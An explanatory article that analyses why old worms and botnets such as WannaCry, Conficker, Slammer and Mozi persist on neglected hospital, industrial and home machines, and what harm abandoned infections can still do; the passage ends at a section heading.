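The vendor said it had to give the U.S. Food and Drug Administration 90 days' notice before anyone could patch the workstations. Nick Mankovich, who was responsible for product security at Philips Healthcare, told AuntMinnie that no such rule existed. More convincingly, he said patching is slow because a faulty patch could disable a machine during a heart procedure and injure the patient. The manufacturer therefore has to test each patch at the factory, and for many kinds of equipment a field engineer then has to check every device that receives it.

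Some medical devices also outlast support for their operating systems. Mankovich said that some last 10 to 12 years. AuntMinnie's *Imaging devices present hidden security risks* describes an X-ray reader introduced in 2003 with Windows 2000 built in. Microsoft ended support for Windows 2000 in 2010, so a hospital that bought the reader new and kept it for ten years got no patches for the last few years. Some imaging devices also cannot run antivirus software.

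The hospital may not be free to fix the problem itself. According to Security Affairs' *Hospitals Falling Victim to Old Malware*, which reports findings from the security firm TrapX, some hospital security teams leave patching to the vendor because their contracts require it. The vendor would then have to pay to test the patch, while the hospital has to deal with the infection. As long as the device still produces usable images, neither has a pressing reason to take it out of service.

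In the largest survey of such equipment, the security firm Palo Alto Networks studied 1.2 million connected devices in hospitals and other organisations in 2018 and 2019. It found that 83% of medical imaging devices ran outdated operating systems. According to Dark Reading's *Over 80% of Medical Imaging Devices Run on Outdated Operating Systems*, 56% of the imaging devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had just stopped supporting for most users, and 27% ran systems that had lost support long before.

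Fortune (2020) and Health Imaging's *83% of medical imaging devices running on outdated operating systems, report finds* both report that the share rose from 56% in 2018 to 83%. This is doubtful, because both attribute the rise to the end of support for Windows 7. If 56% of the devices ran Windows 7, the outdated share before support ended would have been about 27%, not 56%. In any case, the survey measured how many devices lacked support, and an unsupported device isn't necessarily infected.

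Trend Micro's antivirus reports come closer to measuring infection. Government, manufacturing and healthcare together accounted for 34% of its detections of the main Conficker variant in 2016 and 41% in 2017. CyberScoop misread the 41% as healthcare's share alone. Trend Micro suggests that organisations in these industries spend less on upgrades than technology companies, and that their size makes upgrading slow.

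These shares do not show that a hospital computer is more likely to have Conficker than an office computer elsewhere, because we don't know how many of Trend Micro's customers belong to each industry. A security firm's results can vary considerably depending on who its customers are. F-Secure and Check Point, two other firms that eWeek consulted, reported different countries: F-Secure saw the most Conficker traffic from Malaysia, Brazil and Romania, while Check Point's data put India ahead of the United States.

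### Factories and power stations

Installing an update usually means restarting the computer, and if that computer controls a production line, the line stops. The old control program may also fail to run on a newer version of Windows, and Trend Micro notes that rewriting such programs may cost more than it is worth. A factory manager can therefore see the disruption and expense of an update immediately, whereas an orphaned worm may have caused no visible trouble for years.

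Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, publishes quarterly figures for such computers. Its *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Kaspersky products blocked worms on 1.43% of the industrial computers they protected and viruses on 1.29%. The rates vary widely by region, from 0.27% in Canada to 3.41% in Africa for worms, and from 0.12% in Western Europe to 6.03% in Southeast Asia for viruses.

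An antivirus program stopped the malware on these computers, so they are not the ones keeping it alive. The copies came from somewhere else, and Kaspersky thinks high figures probably mean that other computers in the same industry or region lack even basic protection. An investigator can use the blocked attempts to look for the source. If ten protected computers in a plant block the same worm every Monday, the source may be an unprotected machine that someone switches on for the week or a drive that someone carries in.

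Criminals were still spreading many of the worms in these figures. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems. Q1 2026* (2026) reports that Kaspersky blocked worms on 1.60% of computers in the last quarter of 2025 and 1.33% in the next. VPNCentral's *Email-borne worm surge hit industrial control systems worldwide in late 2025* reports that the 2025 figure was 1.6 times that of the quarter before, mostly because of XWorm, which criminals were then sending out in phishing emails. The share must have been about 1% before this campaign, and the rise from that level does not show a comeback of old worms.

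Removable drives give a better idea of how common old malware is. Kaspersky says that most worms and viruses on them are either variants of malware from around 2010 or modern programs that mine cryptocurrency. In the second quarter of 2026, its products blocked threats of any kind from removable drives on only 0.24% of industrial computers, and that share has been falling steadily. The share was 1.11% in Africa, and the highest average for any industry was 0.43%, in electric power. Kaspersky cannot always tell where a threat came from, so the true figures may be higher.

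### Old Windows computers

Conficker's network attack works on unpatched copies of Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003. Owners who have never patched these computers may see no reason to start. Jon Clay of Trend Micro told CyberScoop that Conficker neither steals nor destroys data, so its victims may notice nothing. Some owners had also turned off updates because their copies of Windows were unlicensed.

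Few of these systems remain in ordinary use. Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* gives worldwide shares of 0.61% for Windows 7, 0.19% for Windows XP and 0.13% for the two versions of Windows 8 combined. The figures come from StatCounter, which runs its counter on more than a million websites. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) points out that StatCounter measures page visits rather than machines. A computer inside a scanner or a packing machine may never open a web page, so StatCounter probably misses many of the old systems that matter most here.

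Windows 10 is a much larger group. Microsoft ended regular support for it in October 2025, but in September 2026 it still had 27.77% of the market, and 54.19% in Russia, according to CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026). *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reports a different count, 16.9% of Windows PCs in July.

Older worms are unlikely to survive on most Windows 10 computers. A computer that received its updates until October 2025 has the patch for the flaw WannaCry exploits, and keeps it after support ends. It is still at risk from attacks on flaws discovered later, and from malware that needs no flaw, such as the PlugX worm, which spreads on flash drives. Many Windows 10 computers still receive security updates. Home users in the European Economic Area get them automatically, as ServerNews' *ESU на носу* explains, and Microsoft has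 extended the free programme until October 2027.

The Windows 10 figures still show how replacement slows once the willing owners have moved. The share fell from 43.78% to 27.77% in the year to September 2026, but all of that fall had happened by February, when it was 26.27%. Businesses that stay on Windows 10 now have to pay more each year for updates. TechRadar's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* gives the price as $61 per device in the first year, $122 in the second and $427 for all three. But Lansweeper, which sells software for keeping track of computers, told ServerNews that the remaining machines mostly serve hardware that would cost more to replace than the updates do.

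Home users have a different problem, the price of new hardware. The research institute Fraunhofer Austria estimates that 74 million devices in the EU run Windows 10 and that 41 million of them will never move to a newer version, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *74 миллиона устройств в Европе работают на Windows 10*. Only about 2.8% of the business devices lack the hardware for Windows 11, but the share is considerably higher among home computers. Home users whose computers can't run Windows 11 would have to spend several hundred euros to replace a machine that still works. A seller of refurbished devices commissioned the study and stands to gain from concern about the problem, so the forecast of 41 million calls for some caution.

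### How many computers WannaCry could still infect

Nobody appears to have published a current count of machines exposed to the flaw WannaCry exploits. A month after the 2017 outbreak, *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*, by the internet-scanning company Shodan, found that 91,081 (about 4%) of the 2.3 million machines offering Windows file sharing to the internet were vulnerable.

The share may have been higher inside private networks, which Shodan could not scan. Linux Today's *EternalBlue Vulnerability Scanner Statistics Reveal Exposed Hosts Worldwide* reports the results of a free tool that let people check for the flaw themselves. Of some 537,000 machines that responded, 60,000, or 11%, were vulnerable. Worried people may have been more likely to use the tool, so this percentage does not apply to all networks. But an expert in Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching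 Problem* also thought the attack worked mainly once an intruder was inside a network. Even a new scan of the whole internet would therefore miss many of the machines that could keep WannaCry alive.

The nearest current figure covers old Windows web servers. Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (March 2026) reported more than 227,000 that can no longer get even paid updates from Microsoft. This is good evidence that very old servers are still online, but it doesn't show how many lack the 2017 patch.

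### Cheap devices and servers nobody remembers

Manufacturers have stopped making updates for many routers and cameras. An infected router still provides an internet connection, so its owner has no reason to suspect it. The owner would have to buy a new router to solve a problem that mostly affects strangers.

Newer products can also contain old software. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, from Censys, another company that scans the internet, finds more than 500,000 machines that still identify their web server as Boa, whose development ended in 2005. Some of these devices may be 20 years old, while others may come from manufacturers that kept using Boa long after 2005. The name alone does not show whether a device has a flaw that malware can exploit.

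Forgotten computers can be hard to find even inside a well-run organisation. Some hospitals told the Conficker Working Group that they had cleaned most of their computers but could not fully remove the worm. Joffe suggests in AuntMinnie's *Conficker worm invades U.K. hospital IT network* that the source could be a vendor-controlled device, such as an infusion pump, or a computer in a visitors' lounge that is separate from the main network. Neither may be on any list held by the staff who clean the network.

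Rented servers create similar gaps. In 2020, honeypots run by the security firm Rapid7 received about 1.5 million connections from the cloud company DigitalOcean that used WannaCry's attack code, and about 8 million from Microsoft's cloud service that did not (Rapid7, 2020). Rapid7 suspects that Microsoft made sure its standard server packages had the patch, while DigitalOcean left patching to its customers. A customer who sets up a server for a short project and then forgets it will never install the patch. Another possible explanation is that attackers rented DigitalOcean servers to send the traffic.

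### How clean machines catch it again

A flash drive may soon reinfect a cleaned computer. Conficker hides itself in the drive's recycle bin and adds a file that makes Windows run it automatically. Trend Micro notes that current versions of Windows no longer run programs from flash drives this way, so the drive mainly endangers the old computers that are hardest to patch. The PlugX worm gets around this protection by tricking the user into clicking.

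Shared folders let one infected computer reach many others, and a neglected machine that can write to them can put the malware back each time someone removes it. Kaspersky's products block threats from network folders on only about 0.02% of industrial computers, and those threats are mainly viruses, worms and malware written for the drafting program AutoCAD. Construction has the highest average rates of both viruses and AutoCAD malware, perhaps because building firms exchange so many drawings.

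Backups can restore an infection along with the files. Kaspersky lists backup archives among the infected files that carry worms and viruses through industrial networks. A file infector such as Sality is especially suited to this because a backup of a program folder preserves every infected program in it. An antivirus scan of the running computers will miss these copies unless it also opens the archives.

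AuntMinnie describes how one hospital had to clean its image storage system after Conficker got in. The staff fixed the firewall, wiped the hard drive of every computer on the network and reinstalled uninfected software. The order matters because a freshly installed computer is vulnerable until someone patches it, and an infected computer scanning the network can infect it within minutes. A computer restored from an old disk image (a complete copy of a drive) is at the same risk, even if the image contains no malware.

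Equipment could also arrive infected if the manufacturer installs its software from a contaminated image. Several hospitals suspected the equipment their vendors controlled, but a device that caught Conficker on the hospital's own network would look the same. A hospital can tell which happened only by checking new equipment before connecting it to anything.

### Forgotten machines or newly connected ones

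An infection can last because the same neglected machines stay infected, or because owners keep connecting vulnerable ones. Mohammed and colleagues expected Mozi to shrink as owners patched or discarded their devices. It did not, and they do not settle which explanation is right. Finding and unplugging forgotten machines would end the infection if the same ones stay infected, but it would help only temporarily if owners keep connecting others.

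The best test is to record which devices are infected, then do the same a year later and compare the lists. Suppose a researcher finds 10,000 infected devices each time. If 9,000 are the same, neglect explains most of the infection. If only 500 are the same, the researcher needs to know when the other 9,500 first came online. Old internet scans may show that a device was online for years before it was infected, which would make it a neglected machine that the malware had not reached before.

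| Observation | Forgotten machines | Newly connected machines |
|---|---|---|
| Infected devices a year apart | Mostly the same ones | Mostly different ones |
| First appearance in internet scans | Years before | Shortly before the infection |
| Distribution across networks | Changes slowly | Jumps in networks that had few infections |
| After defenders clean the known devices | The count stays low | The count recovers, on other devices |

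For this test, the researcher needs an identifier that belongs to the device, such as a serial number on its login page or a cryptographic key that it keeps, because internet addresses and Mozi's own IDs don't last long enough. Mohammed and colleagues looked up the roughly 3,000 longest-lived Mozi IDs in Censys' records to find out what the devices were. Most of the services they identified were general ones, such as web servers and the file-sharing protocol that Mozi uses, and only four entries pointed to the camera maker Hikvision. The attacks a device sends don't reliably identify its model either, because a device may attack models other than its own.

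Forgotten machines are the better explanation for Conficker's persistence. Manufacturers stopped selling computers with Windows XP long ago, so a new vulnerable machine appears only when someone restores an old image or takes a computer out of storage. The old computers that remain may still reinfect one another.

Newly connected devices probably matter more for Mozi. Besides the rise in Pakistan, Mohammed and colleagues saw the average number of infected hosts in the Philippines grow from 10 to 70 during their study. Such growth can also come from old devices. A router can become reachable when its provider changes the network, or lose the protection of the 2023 shutdown update when someone resets it.

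Kimwolf, a botnet that still had operators, mainly attacked devices that left an Android debugging service open to the internet. Censys found that the number of these devices dropped immediately after a police operation in March 2026, then quickly returned to about the level of a year earlier. Censys' totals do not show whether the same devices came back online or owners connected others.

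## Why some worms last and others vanish

Neglected computers are open to many worms, but few worms stay on them for years, so a worm's own traits must matter too. WannaCry is the best case for studying those traits because the original and altered copies of it attacked the same computers through the same flaw. By late 2018 the original had almost stopped attacking, while the altered copies were making millions of attempts. WannaCry was still circulating in the summer of 2026.

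### The altered copies of WannaCry

The WannaCry outbreak that began on 12 May 2017 reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, with a ransom demand of $300 in Bitcoin. Britain's National Health Service was one of the best-known victims. Mackenzie reports that more than 97% of detections at the time came from Windows 7, although many people blamed old Windows XP machines.

Although the kill switch was still in place, Sophos's products recorded 5,140,172 WannaCry detections in the last three months of 2018. Each time, another computer had broken into an unpatched one and copied the worm onto it, and Sophos's software then removed the copy. Mackenzie wanted to know why the kill switch was not stopping these attacks and why nobody was complaining about encrypted files.

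He found 12,481 different files among the detections. The original appeared only 40 times, and people testing it could account for every case. In total, 12,005 of the files appeared fewer than 100 times each. The other 476 made up 98.8% of the detections, and just three made up half.

Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8% of the detections. All bypassed the kill switch and had a damaged archive where the working encryption program should have been. He ran a random selection along with the ten most common files, and none encrypted anything or displayed a ransom note.

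The most common file caused 29% of the detections. Somebody uploaded it on 14 May 2017 to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. The next two most common files contain the same damaged archive but bypass the kill switch in other ways. The damage may therefore have come first, and one or more people may then have altered copies of the broken program. These people were probably not WannaCry's makers, and nobody has established whether they meant to release a harmless version.

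### Why the broken copies spread better

The original WannaCry stops if the computer can reach the internet, because it finds the kill-switch domain. Otherwise it encrypts the files, which gives the owner good reason to wipe or replace the computer. Either way, it has little time to spread. A broken copy ignores the domain and does nothing the owner is likely to notice, so it can keep attacking other machines for years.

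The reinfection model shows how large this advantage can be. While most vulnerable machines are still clean, each infection leads to β/δ new ones (the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate), and the worm dies out if this number is below 1. Suppose that, long after the outbreak, each running copy, original or broken, finds a new victim once every 50 days. If owners wipe encrypted machines after two days, each infection with the original leads to 0.04 new ones, while a broken copy that stays unnoticed for 500 days leads to 10.

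Broken copies also keep the original off the machines they occupy. Before WannaCry attacks a computer, it checks whether the computer already has a copy and moves on if it does, even if that copy is broken. Suppose each machine infected with the original would infect three others without broken copies around. If broken copies occupy 80% of vulnerable computers, that number falls to 0.6, and the original dies out. Mackenzie compares this effect to a vaccine but warns against relying on it, because a computer with a broken copy is still unpatched and vulnerable to far worse malware.

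The 40 detections are a poor measure of how many machines still carried the original. Once the kill switch stops a copy, that copy attacks no other machines, so it cannot appear in Sophos's data. Jamie Hankins, who registered the domain with Hutchins, said it had prevented about 60 million ransomware "detonations" in June 2019 alone. That figure presumably counts contacts with the domain, and one machine can make many. Mackenzie takes the figure to mean that thousands of computers might still have had the original, which could start attacking again if the domain lapsed.

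### How common WannaCry still is

Antivirus companies have disagreed about whether WannaCry was growing or declining. Sophos recorded 4.3 million detections in August 2019, about two and a half times its monthly average for late 2018, but Mackenzie cautions that the number of customers sending reports had changed since then. TechTarget's *WannaCry infections continue to spread 2 years later* reports that Malwarebytes had seen a steady decline since 2017, with 4.8 million detections in two years. The article also wrongly describes these detections as nearly 5 million vulnerable devices.

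ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* reports that detections later fell, from 233,000 in 2020 to 100,000 in 2021, and says Trend Micro's data show the same trend. These totals can't be compared with those from Sophos, which recorded more detections on an average day in August 2019 than ITPro gives for all of 2021. ITPro attributes many of the attacks to criminals who still choose to use WannaCry, but one analyst it quotes has a likelier explanation, that most infections in 2022 came from automated campaigns nobody had turned off. Even "campaign" may be too strong a word, because the worm spreads without anyone running it.

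The newest figures count users rather than detections. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026) reports that the company's products protected 71,860 users from ransomware that quarter, and that 7.14% of them, about 5,100 people, had encountered WannaCry. WannaCry was the most common named family, and only a generic label that covers many kinds of ransomware ranked higher.

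The share was almost the same, 7.08%, in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025. Mobile statistics* (2025). Because the total has been falling, a steady share means fewer attacks. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2025. Non-mobile statistics* (2025) reports just under 86,000 users facing any ransomware, about a fifth more than a year later. Like other antivirus figures, these count attempted infections, not machines that carry the worm.

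On 26 July 2026 a honeypot caught a WannaCry file, according to MalwareBazaar (2026), a public collection of malware samples. One security vendor had first seen the identical file in September 2018, so at least one copy was still circulating unchanged after almost eight years. A single catch can't show how many infected machines remain.

### Worms with built-in dates

Some worms are programmed to stop on a set date. Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) explains that every copy of the first version tried the same sequences of addresses, so it never infected many machines. A second version, which began to spread on 19 July, chose addresses at random. At first each infected server infected about 1.8 others an hour, and the worm had reached most of the vulnerable servers by the time it switched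 itself off at midnight.

The switch-off was only temporary, because the program could start again on the first of the month. Servers with wrong clocks had kept the worm going in the meantime, and on 1 August it spread across the internet again. This time each infected server found only about 0.7 others an hour. Staniford and colleagues infer that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of July's total. But the worm kept returning every month, and grew stronger each time. They could not explain this, but suggest that people were connecting new Windows 2000 servers, which included the vulnerable software by default.

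Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, appeared on 4 August and for a while held Code Red back by competing for the same servers. It was set to stop permanently on 1 October 2001 and died out then, while Code Red carried on. Competition was less strict than between the versions of WannaCry. A laboratory in Berkeley recorded about 20,000 attacking hosts that carried two of the three worms then active, Code Red, Code Red II and Nimda.

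Welchia appeared on 18 August 2003, a week after Blaster, and entered Windows computers through the same flaw. It tried to install the missing patch, but also caused considerable damage. Its author set it to remove itself once a computer's clock reached 2004. A wrong clock could delay this, but unlike Code Red, Welchia was not set to start again on a later date.

### Slammer's eight years in memory

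The Slammer worm should have been easy to eliminate, because restarting an infected computer removes it. It began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database, about six months after the company released a patch. The worm is only 376 bytes long and fits into a single packet (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). A vulnerable server that receives the packet immediately begins sending copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allows.

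The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. It contained nothing designed to do harm, but its traffic overloaded networks, disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Within an hour almost every vulnerable machine was infected, and many network operators were blocking the port the worm used, which had few other important uses.

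Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011) notes that Slammer exists only in a computer's working memory. Eight years after the outbreak, the worm was still among the network attacks the company saw most often.

Slammer could last this long because it reinfected machines quickly. During the 2003 outbreak, an average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. On 8 March 2011, Kaspersky recorded attacks from 711 computers. If each still scanned at the 2003 rate, together they would have tried any given address about every 25 minutes. An unpatched server that restarted would then probably have caught the worm again within the hour, unless a filter protected it.

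Many owners also didn't know they had the vulnerable software. *SQL slammer analysed* (Willison, 2003) summarises a study by the security researcher Robert Graham, who found that most infections were in a small version of the database built into other products. Owners were less likely to patch this version or put it behind a firewall.

Slammer then collapsed within days. According to Kaspersky, it had attacked at least 200,000 computers every day for a few months until 9 March 2011. The daily number then fell to about 15,000, and by 12 March the number of attacking computers had dropped from 711 to 296.

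*Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011), a post for the SANS Internet Storm Center, shows the same drop in firewall logs. The logs averaged 136 sources and about 52,000 entries a day in the first eight days of March, and then 41 sources and about 1,100 entries a day in the week from 14 March. Sources fell by 70% but traffic fell by 98%, so a few very active machines may have been sending most of the packets. One reader of Shortt's post found that a single address had sent two-thirds of the Slammer traffic reaching his network between 8 and 10 March.

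Kaspersky examined three possible causes and was not convinced by any of them:

- The earthquake in Japan came on 11 March, after the fall had begun, and Slammer had been attacking only about 150 of the Japanese computers that Kaspersky monitored.
- Microsoft released patches at about the same time, but none concerned the database, and the infected machines had gone without patches for years.
- A large internet provider might have blocked the worm's port, but attacks fell in countries that no single provider serves.

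Slammer sends itself to random addresses, so a provider that blocked a few very active machines in one country would reduce attacks everywhere. Such a filter could have contributed to the drop in attacks, but it would not easily explain why the attacking computers were in almost 50 countries before the drop and only 18 afterwards.

A volunteer clean-up in October 2010 is another possible cause of SQL Slammer's collapse five months later. In *SQL Slammer Clean-up*, Liston (2010) says he chose the worm partly because no criminal organisation was behind it, so volunteers would run little risk. He tracked 47 addresses that had contacted his sensors on more than ten days that month. Nearly 13 seemed to have fallen silent by the end, but the daily number of sources had risen from 54 to 79. The campaign may have removed a few important machines, but its results don't point to a later collapse.

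Slammer's traffic later seemed to come back. *An analysis on the re-emergence of SQL Slammer worm* (Chindipha and Irwin, 2017) found it increasing at a South African university's network telescopes from 2014 to 2016. The security firm Check Point saw a surge of attempted attacks on networks in 172 countries between 28 November and 4 December 2016. The company claimed that the worm had barely appeared in the previous decade, but Kaspersky's figures for early 2011 contradict this. Check Point's *April's Most Wanted Malware* (2017) reported that a later resurgence had affected 4% of businesses.

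These reports are poor evidence that the worm had infected new servers. Maya Horowitz of Check Point told SC Media that the company had seen attempts to spread but not the worm itself. Anyone can send a Slammer packet on purpose, with a forged return address.

The Slammer worm seemed to have disappeared by 2023. In *Slammer* (2023), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, John Kristoff describes recording traffic at about 300 systems around the world for several weeks and receiving no Slammer packets. A single infected machine sending packets at the average 2003 rate should have reached one of those systems about once an hour. This is strong evidence that Slammer no longer runs on the open internet, though filters left over from 2003 could hide a few infected machines.

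### Witty damaged the machines it needed

Witty appeared on 19 March 2004, one day after the flaw it exploited in Internet Security Systems' firewall products became public. Like Slammer, it spread in single packets, lasted only until a restart and infected most vulnerable machines within an hour. But it destroyed data on the computers it used to spread.

The Witty worm made each infected machine send 20,000 packets, overwrite a random part of its hard drive, and then begin again (CAIDA, 2004). *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) notes that this eventually made the machine unusable. Witty infected about 12,000 computers, and half of them had stopped sending packets 12 hours after the outbreak began.

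An infected machine sent 20,000 packets before it did any damage. About 61% of the infected machines sent between 11 and 60 packets a second, so they overwrote part of the drive once every 6 to 30 minutes. In *Witty once more*, F-Secure's Mikko (2004) thought the count of 12,000 infected machines was too low, partly because many had destroyed themselves before anyone could see them. That is doubtful, because CAIDA's telescope covers one address in 256, so about 78 of a machine's first 20,000 packets should have reached it. His other reason, that some infected machines were behind additional firewalls that could have kept their packets from getting out, is more convincing.

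CAIDA attributes Witty's rapid decline to the damage it did, to filtering and to owners patching their machines. The comparison with Slammer suggests that the damage mattered, but it can't show how much, because the worms differed in other ways. Witty had far fewer vulnerable machines to infect. Its victims had also installed security software, so they were probably quicker to notice a problem than Slammer victims who didn't know they had a database.

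### Blaster a year after the outbreak

Blaster began to spread on 11 August 2003. It had no final stopping date, did not damage the disk, and started again whenever the computer restarted. A network telescope of about 16 million unused addresses detected roughly 106,000 addresses scanning for the flaw Blaster exploited in one day. The hourly count of these addresses began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak and halved about every 12 hours.

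At that rate, Blaster would have vanished in less than nine days. But the decline stopped after about four days, and a year later the telescope still recorded up to 4,100 addresses a day. In January 2004 Microsoft released a removal tool that, by its own count, helped clean 8 million computers. The telescope's counts hardly changed that month, which suggests the tool missed most of the machines still scanning.

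Some of the later infections were probably new. When researchers grouped the addresses into blocks of 65,536, 37% of the blocks infected in 2004 had not been infected during the outbreak. Some machines could have moved between blocks when their providers reassigned addresses, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reports that Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of the worm a day two years after the outbreak. Microsoft found few copies on computers with Windows XP Service Pack 2, which turned on the firewall by default.

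### Comparing the traits

| Worm | Survives a restart | Needs a server to spread | Harms its host | Stop condition | Carries its own copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | No | No | Little | Pauses every month | Yes | Returned each month, even after Code Red II had ended |
| Code Red II | No, but its backdoor does | No | Opens a backdoor; crashes Windows NT | Final date | Yes | Ended on 1 October 2001 |
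| Slammer | No | No | No, but overloads its network | None | Yes | Lasted eight years, then collapsed |
| Blaster | Yes | No | Little | None | Yes | Still active after two years |
| Welchia | Yes | No | Little lasting damage | Final date | Yes | Set to remove itself in 2004 |
| Witty | No | No | Destroys data | None | Yes | Half inactive within 12 hours |
| WannaCry, original | Yes | No | Encrypts files | Kill switch | Yes | Almost no attacks by late 2018 |
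| WannaCry, altered | Yes | No | No visible damage | Bypassed | Yes | Millions of attempts in 2018 and 2019 |

All eight programs in the table supply their own copies and can spread without a server, so the table can't show whether these traits matter. They probably do, because if new victims have to download the malware from its operator's server, it stops spreading when that server goes offline. Mozi, for example, avoids this problem because new victims download it from devices that are already infected.

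A worm can persist without surviving restarts, as Slammer did for years. Surviving them may matter more for worms that take weeks to find a new victim, because a restarted machine could stay clean long enough for its owner to patch it.

The clearest pattern is that the worms that ended early either destroyed or locked up data, or had a condition that could stop them for good. This was true of Code Red II, Welchia, Witty and the original WannaCry, and of none of the other four. If four of the eight worms had been given one of these traits at random, the chance that they would be exactly the four that ended early would be 1 in 70.

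That calculation makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. It combines two traits into one after the outcomes are known, and leaves out Code Red's monthly pause because the worm came back. A worm that removes itself on a fixed date is not evidence of why other worms disappear. Welchia's row is based on its design, and the two versions of WannaCry are not independent cases. The outcomes depend on the machines each worm attacked as well as on its code.

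The table also leaves out worms that failed from the start. All eight programs in it spread widely enough for researchers to study. The first version of Code Red, for example, has no row because it reached few machines. A fair test would record the traits of every worm released in a given period and follow them for years.

The altered copies of WannaCry come closer to such a test because they share a flaw and a set of possible victims. At least 2,249 of the 2,725 copies Mackenzie examined appeared fewer than 100 times each. They too bypassed the kill switch and had a damaged archive, so those two traits were not enough to make a copy common. The most successful file had existed since the first days of the outbreak, when many more computers were unpatched, so an early start may have mattered as much as anything in its code. Even the rare files had reached at least one Sophos customer. In 2019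 an executive at the security company Chronicle told TechTarget that VirusTotal had received more than 500,000 distinct copies, but many of those may never have infected anything.

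## Judging what harm an abandoned infection can still do

The worms that last longest usually do little damage that an owner would notice, so they can look harmless once their makers have gone. An abandoned infection can still do harm in four ways:

- The program goes on doing what its makers built it to do.
- Its traffic burdens networks.
- Its presence is a sign that other attackers could get into the machine too.
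- Somebody new takes control of it.

Defenders can deal with one of these and leave the others. For example, when CrowdStrike cut Sality off from its operator, it made a takeover harder but did not stop the programs already running on the infected machines.

### Damage and traffic without an operator

Malware can keep doing damage if it needs no further instructions. The clipboard program on Sality machines can keep diverting payments. The PlugX worm still copies documents into hidden folders on flash drives, so the documents may leave the building even if nobody is waiting to collect them. Conficker has no working payload, but it turns off Windows updates and disables antivirus programs.

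The load an infection puts on networks depends much more on how fast each machine sends than on how many machines are infected. Slammer overloaded networks in 2003 because each infected machine sent packets as fast as its connection allowed. Mozi has far more infected devices than Slammer had in its last years, but its traffic is light. Mohammed and colleagues counted 694,536 Mozi packets at about 2,300 unused addresses over ten months, or roughly one packet per address per day.

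For comparison, the researchers watched a botnet that still had an operator. It sent 166,432 packets from only 2,866 addresses, an average of about 58 per address, compared with about four for Mozi. The gap may be exaggerated because a Mozi device that changes address can look like several devices.

Mozi accounted for 80.8% of the addresses that sent the researchers this type of attack, but they report that it sent only 2.96% of the packets. The second figure is doubtful, because elsewhere they give the telescope's total as 2.17 million packets, and Mozi's packets would be about a third of that. Even so, one packet a day hardly burdens the network, though it is a nuisance for people who study attacks.

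### What an old infection reveals about a machine

A computer that has had Conficker for years has probably gone just as long without updates or working antivirus software. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of GameoverZeus addresses also appeared among Conficker's over six weeks, or 6% when matched by day. This suggests that computers with Conficker often have newer infections too.

Even 6% is far more overlap between the logs than would be expected if the infections were independent and evenly spread, because each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers. Some of the overlap must come from offices and homes where different computers share an address, and some from countries where both infections were common.

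The Delft researchers also cite a study of 85 blacklists of malicious addresses, in which independent lists typically had less than 1% in common. This comparison makes the overlap look more striking than it is, because blacklists are usually incomplete and two of them can miss each other's entries even when the same machines are behind both.

The 15% is the share of GameoverZeus addresses that also had Conficker, but an internet provider with a list of Conficker customers needs to know how many of them also have something worse. About 284,000 of the 12 million Conficker addresses, or 2.4%, were also on the GameoverZeus list. The share with any other malware was probably higher, because GameoverZeus was one of many possible second infections, but nobody measured it.

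The overlap also doesn't show that Conficker enabled the GameoverZeus infections. Conficker weakens a computer's defences, but a computer whose owner never installs updates could also catch both separately. In that case, removing Conficker would leave the computer almost as exposed as before.

### Who can give orders that the malware accepts

To take over an abandoned infection, a stranger has to reach the infected machines and get them to accept a command. Acquiring a lapsed domain or address may be enough to reach them. Whether they then accept a command depends on how the malware checks where commands come from.

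Conficker and Mozi check for a signature made with their makers' secret key. Each copy of the malware carries only the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one, so a stranger who takes the program apart still cannot sign commands.

Encryption alone does not offer this protection. The PlugX worm encrypts its traffic, but Aimé and Meslay found that it does not use a public key to check who is at the other end. Infected machines will therefore accept commands from anyone who controls the right address or can intercept traffic on its way there, and that could include a network operator or a government.

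It also matters what the signature covers, which is why Sality's two networks have separate rows in the table.

| Family | What infected machines check | Who could give them orders | What a stranger gains from the domain or address alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | A signature on the downloaded file | Whoever has the makers' key | The addresses of infected machines |
| PlugX worm | Nothing that identifies the sender | Whoever holds the address or intercepts its traffic | Full control |
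| Mozi | A signature on the configuration file | Whoever has the signing keys | Reports from infected devices |
| Sality, larger network | A signature on the list of web addresses only | Whoever has the key, or controls a listed website | The ability to supply programs |
| Sality, smaller network | Signatures on the list and the programs | Whoever has the key | No control |

Many devices infected with Mozi still try to contact a website that is now offline. Someone who took over that website might learn where the devices are, but would need the keys to command them.

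A signature protects only the command channel, and only while the key stays secret. A stranger who cannot command Mozi can still break into a router it infected through the same flaw Mozi used.

### How Turla used an old criminal infection

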